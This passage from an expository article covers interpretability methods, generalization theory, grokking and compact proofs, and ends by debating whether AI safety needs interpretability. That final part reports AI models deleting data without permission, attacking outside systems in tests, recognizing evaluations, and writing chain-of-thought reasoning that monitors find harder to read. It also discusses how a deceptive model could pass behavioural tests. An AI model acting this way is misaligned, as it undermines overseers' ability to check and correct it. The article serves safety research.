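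The passes are harder to interpret, because a circuit passes whenever the test finds no significant violation, and that can happen because there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation. Bordt and colleagues list concluding that a hypothesis is true because a test did not reject it among the common errors in applied statistics. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that did far better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the rest would pass.

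More flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to show, at the 5 per cent level, that it is more faithful than over 90 per cent of all such random circuits. The circuits for years and for Mary and John passed even when the random circuits were 90 per cent as large as the whole model, so their faithfulness is unlikely to be due to chance.

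Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. But when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activations with those from a corrupted input, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit for years or only the one for Mary and John. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

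### Realism, simplicity and usefulness

Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, and that the goal is to discover it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute this, but argues that discovering the algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. For example, the network with parts A and B has a correct circuit, but no amount of watching the network run normally would show which circuit it is.

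Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend comparing explanations by simplicity and other qualities that philosophers of science consider signs of truth. They cite two published explanations of the same model that seemed valid but contradicted each other. Simplicity can mean having the fewest parts, the shortest description or the shortest program that generates the explanation, and these may rank explanations differently. In the example, counting parts leaves A and B tied and rules out the circuit with both parts, which the forced runs show to be correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give equal prominence to fruitfulness, an explanation's ability to predict observations that nobody had when it was proposed. Fruitfulness is a better guide here because the forced runs are such observations.

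On a more practical view, an explanation only has to be useful, for instance in making a model forget something or in building a more robust classifier. This is reasonable if the only claim is that the method works for that purpose. But a benchmark of usefulness also needs a null model, because if features from a random network did the job equally well, the success would be no evidence about what the trained network had learned. The paper does not require the statistical framework for exploratory work that only generates hypotheses or for studies of what users understand.

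Bordt and colleagues also take a statistical view, but they treat explanations as descriptive statistics, without a causal model. According to the paper, this is adequate for questions about normal runs but not for claims that a part carries out a step, because those claims are about interventions. Bordt and colleagues also observe that a post-hoc method applies the same statistic to every model, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability search for a statistic that reveals something about one particular model. That search can involve many attempts, and the failed ones also count as tests.

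### Reporting more than one explanation

According to the paper, researchers should state the task, the residual risk and the null model, and report every explanation that the evidence allows instead of picking one. One Bayesian way to do this is to give each explanation a prior probability and update it with each observation. If the four circuits in the example start out equally likely, normal runs soon rule out the circuit with neither part and leave the other three at one third each, however many more normal runs follow. A run with $X=0$ and A forced to 1 rules out the circuit with only B, and the matching run with B forced to 1 rules out the circuit with only A.

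Maleki and colleagues, the statisticians who called in 2026 for an equivalent of $R^2$ and corrections for multiple testing, point out that a method can give good estimates but invalid margins of error. They mention selective inference as one remedy, which adjusts the margins when the same data were used to choose what to estimate. This problem arises whenever someone finds a circuit and tests it on the same prompts.

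In some statistical problems, the data contain enough information to find the answer, but no known algorithm can find it in a practical amount of time. If finding circuits is such a problem, richer questions could make the right circuit identifiable in principle without giving researchers a practical way to find it.

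## Explaining why networks generalize

Statistical learning theory provides ways to test explanations of networks, and some researchers hope that such explanations can also help improve the theory. The theory's capacity bounds are useless for large networks, as the pneumonia network's margin of 27 showed. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported an experiment suggesting that the problem goes deeper than overly pessimistic bounds.

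### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard collection of photographs with random ones and trained ordinary image-recognition networks on them. The networks reached almost zero error on the training images, even though the labels had no relation to the images. With the original labels, the same networks also fitted the training images and did well on new ones. The team also proved that a network needs surprisingly few parameters to fit arbitrary labels. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 parameters.

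Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment counts against the possible reply that training reaches only a small, low-capacity part of a network's hypothesis class. With ten classes and random labels, every classifier has a risk of 0.9. If training could reach only a low-capacity set of functions, the empirical risk would also be close to 0.9. It was close to zero, so the generalization gap was about 0.9. A bound that depends only on which functions training can reach must allow for this case, so it cannot guarantee a small gap on the real labels. Uniform stability has the same problem, because its definition covers every training set, including randomly labelled ones.

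The team then switched off three techniques for preventing overfitting: dropout, a penalty on large weights, and training on altered copies of the images. The networks still did well on new photographs, though slightly worse than before.

Researchers call it benign interpolation when a model fits its training data perfectly and still performs well on new cases. This is most puzzling when the labels are noisy. If even the best possible classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a network with no training errors has a test error at least 10 percentage points above its training error, however much data it trains on. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern, double descent. As they enlarged a model, its test error fell and then rose until the model was just big enough to fit all the training data. Beyond that size the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.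 Critics replied that for several kinds of model the second fall disappears if capacity is measured differently, but they did not examine deep networks.

### The appeal to simplicity

Most proposed explanations hold that training favours simple functions among the many that fit the data. This can be proved for linear regression with at least as many variables as cases, where gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For neural networks, some researchers propose that training favours functions that a short computer program could calculate.

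Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class, and that nobody has proved a comparable result about the simplicity of a single function. Capacity and simplicity need not match, since a class of three very complicated functions has low capacity, while the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have only one parameter, have an infinite VC dimension. A function's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. The description-length bound does apply to single models, but it is tight only if a code chosen in advance gives short strings to models that fit the data, and it does not explain why real data should suit that code.

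Networks may generalize because the world is simple, though Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too sweeping to explain much. Another possible reason is that people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A more modest explanation differs from one subject to the next. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have a particular statistical structure that deep networks are good at exploiting, and Damien Teney and colleagues found that the usual preference for simple functions suits images better than tables of data. This modest explanation is the easiest to test because researchers can look for a specific structure in the data and the network.

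### Choosing a network at random

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) asked how much of the explanation depends on the training procedure. They proved that a network often generalizes if its weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit the training data, although nobody could draw them this way in practice.

A simplified version of the argument compares two volumes. Let $p$ be the share of all weight settings that compute the right function. These settings always fit the data. A setting with a risk above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance of drawing a bad setting is therefore at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

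$$\varepsilon=\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Even if only one setting in $2^{1000}$ computes the right function, 100,000 examples guarantee a risk below 0.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The formula resembles the description-length bound, with $p$ in place of $2^{-b}$.

The hard part is to show that $p$ is not much smaller still. Madhow and Wang assume that a small network, with $w$ neurons per layer and $d$ layers, explains the data. A large network, with $W$ neurons per layer and $D$ layers, can imitate the small one in very many ways. They prove that the risk shrinks as $wdWD/n$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If the small network has 3 layers of 10 neurons and the large one has 10 layers of 1,000, $wdWD$ is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights between its hidden layers.

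The result extends to data with some wrong labels, but if a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least about the network's width $W$ times that fraction. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, the bound is useless unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. The theorem also assumes that a small network can explain the data, which is the kind of assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues want someone to defend. Taking a trained network apart is one way to find out whether such a compact solution exists for a given task.

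### Delayed generalization on modular addition

The best-known attempt concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of the table for such operations. The networks soon got the training examples right but did badly on the rest for a long time, then improved abruptly, which Power's team called grokking. Capacity cannot explain the late improvement, because the hypothesis class stays the same throughout and the training error is already close to zero beforehand.

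Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm of a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes $\theta_a=2\pi ka/113$, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It then multiplies these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using identities such as

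$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the correct sum. At a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.9985. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five frequencies, because a wrong answer that comes close at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

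Once they knew the frequencies, Nanda's team could track how the algorithm developed during training. When they removed everything except these frequencies from the network's output, the loss began to fall well before test accuracy rose. When they instead removed only these frequencies, the loss on the training examples fell at first, while the network was memorizing, and then rose as the network came to depend on the algorithm. The team concluded that the network had built the algorithm gradually while memorized answers still interfered with it. Test accuracy jumped when the penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers.

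Both measures require the five frequencies, which the team found by studying the network after training. The team could therefore show afterwards that the change had been gradual, but could not have predicted it for a task whose algorithm nobody knew.

### Disputes about the algorithm and the delay

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some similar networks add differently, by averaging the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies close to the centre when the two angles are nearly opposite, so these networks, unlike Nanda's, give a weak signal for such pairs. Even networks with the same design use different frequencies if they start from different random weights. Levine describes a theorem by Giovanni Marchetti and colleagues that explains why wave-like weights appear at all. Under certain conditions, they must appear if shifting a network's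 input around the circle leaves its output unchanged. The theorem does not determine which frequencies a network will learn.

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about networks trained on other finite groups, such as the ways of reordering five objects. The two contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite come from this disagreement. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices, while Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded that they sort the reorderings into families derived from smaller groups.

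It is also unclear how much the algorithm explains about the delay. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) points out that other researchers have observed grokking in linear regression, where there is no such circuit to learn. Some accounts attribute the delay to how the size of the weights changes during training. Others propose that the last layer first fits the data using nearly random features, and the earlier layers learn useful features later. These accounts are compatible with Nanda's algorithm, which describes what the network ended up computing.

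### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, addresses a more general question: which of several solutions do the data favour? Its answer also rests on volume. Let $K(w)$ be the amount by which the risk at weight setting $w$ exceeds the lowest possible risk, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the share of all settings for which $K(w)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$,

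$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\big(\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that matters less. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. A small $\lambda$ means that many settings are almost as good as the best one.

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1. If $K=a^2+b^2$, the good settings form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. In every bowl-shaped case, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. Now suppose the model multiplies its input by $ab$ and the right output is always zero, so that $K$ is proportional to $a^2b^2$. If either weight is zero, the other can take any value. Levine uses this function as an example and shows that $\lambda$ is only ½. For $K=a^2b^2$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the good settings cover 5.6 per cent of the square, compared with 0.008 per cent for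 the bowl. Neural networks are singular models because, as in the second case, many of their weight settings compute the same function.

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior distribution $\varphi$ over the weights and multiplies it at each setting by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. After rescaling, the result is the posterior distribution. The free energy summarizes the total posterior weight of a region around a solution $w^*$:

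$$F_n=-\ln\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw\approx nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\ln n.$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. The second term arises because $n$ examples can barely distinguish settings whose risks differ by less than about $1/n$. The share of settings whose risk is that close to the lowest is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of that share is $\lambda\ln n$.

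Watanabe also proved that averaging predictions over the posterior gives an expected excess risk of about $\lambda/n$. This result is closer to the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues find missing than the general appeals to simplicity are. But it holds only for large samples, assumes that some weight setting gives the true distribution, and applies to an average over many networks rather than to the single network an engineer trains.

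### When the preferred solution switches

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.01 and $\lambda=10$, while solution B has a loss of 0 and $\lambda=50$. Their free energies depend on the number of examples:

| Examples | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 |
| 43,000 | 537 | 533 |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 |

A has more posterior weight than B until $0.01n=40\ln n$, at about 43,000 examples. With less data, A's small errors reduce its weight less than B's complexity reduces B's. The switch is abrupt, and 1,000 examples past the crossing point B has more than 8,000 times A's posterior weight. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms.

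Grokking happens as training continues on a fixed dataset, so it differs from a switch of this kind, which happens as the amount of data $n$ grows. Cullen and colleagues therefore separate which solution the posterior concentrates on from when training moves to it. The free energy determines only the first.

### Estimating the coefficient during training

Mathematicians can calculate $\lambda$ exactly only for a limited range of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists mixture models and deep linear networks among them, and adds an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a new upper bound on $\lambda$ for three-layer networks.

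For larger networks, researchers estimate a local version of $\lambda$ with a method that Edmund Lau and colleagues developed. It starts from the trained weights $w^*$ and takes many gradient steps with added noise, while a pull towards $w^*$ keeps the weights nearby. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\big(\bar L-L_n(w^*)\big),$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss along the way. If the loss with 10,000 examples rises from 0.100 to an average of 0.120, the estimate is about 22. When many directions hardly affect the loss, the weights can wander without raising it much, so the estimate is low. It can be hard to tell whether the weights have wandered for long enough, and choosing the method's settings can take a lot of computation.

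Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked this estimate during the training of small transformers. Changes in its curve coincided with stages in a language model's learning. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and then developed attention heads that continue a repeated passage. The match suggests that $\lambda$ reflects the network's development, but it does not show that changes in $\lambda$ cause the stages.

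Cullen and colleagues applied the method to grokking. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53, from 100 random starts. The estimate of $\lambda$ peaked and then fell as accuracy on held-out pairs rose, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate uses only training data and, unlike Nanda's measures, requires no knowledge of the algorithm the network learns. The average curvature of the loss behaved similarly at first but later rose again while $\lambda$ kept falling. Curvature has a known weakness as a measure of complexity, because doubling the weights into a neuron in a ReLU network and halving those out of it changes the curvature but not the function. This rescaling leaves $\lambda$ unchanged.

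Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as a move from a memorizing solution with a high $\lambda$ to a generalizing one with a low $\lambda$. Their formulas do not establish that the memorizing solution has the higher $\lambda$. For this network, they give a $\lambda$ of at most about 27,000 for memorizing and about 81,000 for a typical generalizing solution, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first treats the first layer's weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues note that the actual value for a generalizing solution may be lower if fewer neurons do distinct work, but it would fall below 27,000 only if about a third of the neurons or fewer did so. The measured fall is therefore better evidence for their account than the formulas are.

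Other work tries to control which solution a network learns. *Patterning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss. The paper uses susceptibilities, which measure how a network's structure responds to small changes in the training data, to work out which data would lead to a chosen solution.

### From Bayesian theory to gradient training

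Gradient training follows a single path through the weights and may never reach the region where the posterior is concentrated. Under some conditions, noisy gradient steps of constant size behave approximately like draws from a posterior, which gives some reason to expect the theory to apply to gradient training. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) follows earlier work in treating the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model. That justifies measuring $\lambda$ at each point, but it does not explain why training takes that path. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory can predict which solutions gradient descent selects, and Cullen and colleagues also say that a complete connection between the two is missing.

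### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of a network can also support a guarantee about that network, without any theory of how training produced it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no ordinary neurons. On average, they were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

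The networks give the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets about 53 per cent of the attention. If the other numbers are much smaller, the 40 gets nearly all the attention.

To turn this account into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number. They prove that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

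The simplest program tries all 16,777,216 inputs and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter one can rely on the explanation, but must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose copying the largest number puts the right answer ahead by 5 points, and the unexplained parts could reduce this lead by at most 2. The network is then certain to answer correctly. If the lead is 1.5, the program has to count the input as an error, even if the network gets it right. In effect, this is an ablation that gives each unexplained part the most damaging value it could have.

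One of the shorter proofs uses the fact that attention mixes contributions from the four numbers. If the network is right whenever the input contains only the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right when several different numbers replace that other one. The program therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. An even shorter proof uses the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case in each group.

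| Proof | Approximate computing steps | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| the same, without knowing which parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The last two proofs are about equally long, but one uses the fact that some parts of the calculation hardly change with the input, which doubles the accuracy it can prove. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using a single type of proof that treats the attention scores as depending only on a number's size. Networks that fitted this description more closely tended to have higher proved accuracy, although in the clearest case the fit accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation. Proved accuracy can therefore be used to test faithfulness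 without relying on a choice of test prompts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising method because they reward accuracy and brevity together. Jaburi had contributed to one of the proofs in the paper. Wilson Wu, Jaburi and others later applied the method to the networks that combine reorderings, whose explanation was disputed. They could not prove a useful bound on accuracy from either earlier explanation, but their own fuller account gave strong bounds for many of the networks. This suggests that both earlier explanations were incomplete.

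### Why unexplained errors block larger proofs

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that small errors build up. The attention scores in these transformers come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the final product with a simple pattern causes only a small error. Replacing each matrix separately would shorten the proof, but the calculation must then allow for the worst possible combination of the separate errors. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof no longer guaranteed a useful level of accuracy.

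More layers would probably make this worse. If each of 20 layers could at worst triple an error, the proof would have to allow for growth by a factor of 3.5 billion, even if errors in the real network hardly grew. A proof could avoid this by showing why the errors do not reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists, because the errors look like noise. They suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. An estimate would lack the certainty that made the proofs attractive, and that certainty matters most in safety work, where a rare failure may be the main concern.

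Even at this small scale, they also could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no major new insight into the networks. The task made the guarantee easier to state, because every possible input is known and equally likely. Nobody can write down the distribution of X-rays or conversations that a real system will receive.

### Scale-aware interpretability

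Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalization, a set of techniques from physics, to bound the influence of unexplained details. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. Renormalization moves from a detailed description of a system to a coarser one in steps. At each step, physicists average over the finest details and adjust the remaining quantities so that the coarser description still predicts the same large-scale measurements. A quantity is relevant if its influence grows as the description gets coarser, and irrelevant if its influence shrinks.

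If the unexplained details in a network were irrelevant in this sense, their combined effect would have a limit. Suppose each step passes on half of the error it receives and adds a new error the same size as the first. The total would never exceed twice the first error, however many steps there were. Greenspan and colleagues use the term "separation of scales" for the condition that lets one ignore fine details, and they want tools that either guarantee this condition or detect when it fails.

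Distance or energy provides a natural scale in physics, but it is unclear what should count as fine or coarse in a neural network. The scale is clearest in an image generator that works by removing noise, where it is set by the noise level. The generator determines the overall composition at high noise and the textures at low noise. Language models might have several scales, such as the length of text over which a topic or a grammatical pattern persists. Researchers also impose scales, for example when they choose the size of a sparse autoencoder. A small one may learn a single feature for scientists, while a larger one learns separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues want such choices to match the finest distinctions that the network has learned.

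The paper is a research agenda. It does not claim that modern networks meet the conditions under which renormalization works in physics, and it does not predict that a single correct scale exists for every network. To help with proofs like those of Gross and colleagues, someone would have to find a scale on which the leftover errors shrink from step to step, and show that they do so for every input the guarantee covers.

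## The argument that safety needs interpretability

Gross and colleagues could check their small transformers on every possible input. Nobody can do that for a commercial language model, so developers test its behaviour on a sample of tasks. Many people who work on AI safety doubt that such tests can rule out the most dangerous failures. They argue that tests reveal little about rare failures or unfamiliar conditions, that models with different aims can pass the same tests, and that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Evidence from inside the model might reveal dangers that these tests miss.

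### What a perfect test record proves

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability $p$. The chance of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$. A perfect record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, every failure rate that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. This leaves

$$p\le\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, which still allows a million failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure.

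OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large test of the company's most capable released model. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra carry out the last step of each in a simulation, and used an automated monitor to rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or more, for actions such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received a 4, the rating for actions that are part of a broader plan against the developers' intentions. Even if the monitor missed no such actions, the formula shows that their true rate could be as high as about 55 per million uses.

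That limit applies only to tasks like the ones tested, and OpenAI warns that its staff's work differs from what outside customers do. Even a small change in the instructions can matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it. Yet in OpenAI's own test, which also used very hard cybersecurity problems and included a forbidden target, Astra had made no attacks.

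### Different models that pass the same tests

As the pneumonia network showed, a high test score does not reveal which rule a model has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

Someone testing a language model has the same difficulty. One model might try to do what its developers want, while another has a different aim and behaves well only while it expects people to check. If both give the same outputs throughout training and testing, the tester can't use those outputs to tell them apart.

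This shows that a harmful aim could survive training, but not that it is likely to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, conceded in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the case for deceit or power-seeking emerging in training rested on "vague theoretical arguments", and that nobody had seen solid evidence of either in truly real-world conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI treats this as a severe case of misaligned behaviour, but it attributes most such behaviour in coding to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, neither of which requires a hidden aim.

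### Models that recognize tests

Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of the tests it takes and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate $r$ whenever it believes a task is real. Testers will measure a rate of

$$(1-a)\,r.$$

If the model recognizes half the tests, its true failure rate is twice the measured rate. If it recognizes 99 per cent of them, 3,000 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10 per cent in real use. If it recognizes every test, the results put no limit on $r$.

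Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but it had only three days for testing and did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

These percentages are not estimates of $a$. A model can recognize a test without saying so, or mention that it might be in one without behaving any differently. In OpenAI's simulation, 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs contained a remark of this kind, compared with 2.8 per cent of its predecessor's. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had made such a remark, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer ratings of 3 than its predecessor. Recognition that Astra put into words therefore cannot explain its better record, though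 unstated recognition might.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's challenges were simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only after correctly concluding that no real system was at risk, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a simulation. AISI did not know how much this reasoning had influenced Astra. It also noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before breaking the rules.

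### Evidence from inside the model

Amodei compares testing a model's behaviour for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell you something, but they are obviously unreliable. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably reveal a tendency to lie or to seek power. Developers would also use it to look for jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards, which people can now find only by trying them. They would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again to check whether the problem remained.

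Such a scan could in principle distinguish two models that give the same answer to every test question. Suppose only one of them bases its answers on an internal estimate of whether it is taking a test. If researchers use activation patching to switch that estimate from "test" to "real use", only that model's output will change. But they have to find the right activations first, and a second copy of the estimate elsewhere in the network could hide the effect, as backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

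A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a critical essay by Neel Nanda, gives another reason to examine a model's internals. Companies train models heavily to sound friendly, so a model's activations may be a more reliable guide than its words. That advantage could disappear if developers also trained models to look good when their activations are examined.

Amodei wrote that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. He expected a reliable way to scan models within 5 to 10 years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to be able to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. To gain time, he recommended more research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. He argued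 that if democracies led China by one or two years, they could use some of that time for interpretability. He opposed legally requiring companies to scan their models because nobody yet knew what such a law should require.

### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Developers already have one way to look beyond a model's final answers. Most leading models work through problems in a written chain of thought, which a second model can read for signs of misbehaviour. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

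OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, a second model, the monitor, read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of text, mainly because Astra tended to write less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. In one set of health questions, the gap remained even when the texts were equally long. A change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors still did much better when they could also read the reasoning.

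Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except a question about a public official, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly. It probably didn't need written reasoning for that question, and OpenAI has found no sign that it can hide the reasoning for a harder task in unrelated text. OpenAI also stresses that most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to do so, and that Astra breaks fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor.

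Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's design does not explain the model's greater control over its reasoning.

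OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading the chain of thought, and it is investigating monitors that read activations. Astra's results increase the need for such methods without making activations easier to interpret.

### Whether a scan can rule out deception

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. In his 2025 essay, he explains why he changed his mind. He accepts that behavioural tests are flawed, but thinks that people who dwell on those flaws overlook equally serious ones in interpretability. Its tools make errors, and failing to find deception inside a model does not prove there is none. He asks whether researchers would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to be sure.

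Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that either approach can achieve this without a major breakthrough when the systems are far more intelligent than people. He is not very confident, because he is forecasting future research and AI systems may do much of it. He also acknowledges that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path.

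One commenter replied to the essay that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part. Another objected that no explanation so far had covered more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it dealt with. Nanda added that features researchers seemed to understand might carry information nobody had noticed.

Someone else suggested an easier target than finding every instance of deception. If each generation of models helps to build the next, it may be enough to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. This would still require a measure that rises when deception does, and the measure could fall if a model got better at hiding its deception.

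People also disagreed about who would believe the results. Amodei hopes that catching a model thinking deceitfully would settle a polarized debate, but a commenter who works on controlling untrusted models doubted that evidence other than behaviour would convince people.

### Networks too large for a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that large networks are complex systems, which scientists rarely understand by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not track every molecule in the air. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough to keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured everything the model did, the model could probably be far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave things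 out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to lose the unusual cases, where risks often arise.

This argument is persuasive when applied to complete explanations. Nanda's account of modular addition takes only a few lines, but a few lines of code could also replace that network. A safety question may need a much less complete answer. Whether a model changes its behaviour during tests is a single property, and the evidence for it could be short even if a full explanation of the model is not. Another possible reply is Greenspan and colleagues' plan to limit the influence of whatever a short description leaves out, though nobody has yet done this for a large model.

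Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explaining behaviour neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit, but not to looking inside networks. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, for instance to make a model more honest. A scan of the kind Amodei wants might not need detail at the level of neurons or circuits.

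### False confidence and faster progress

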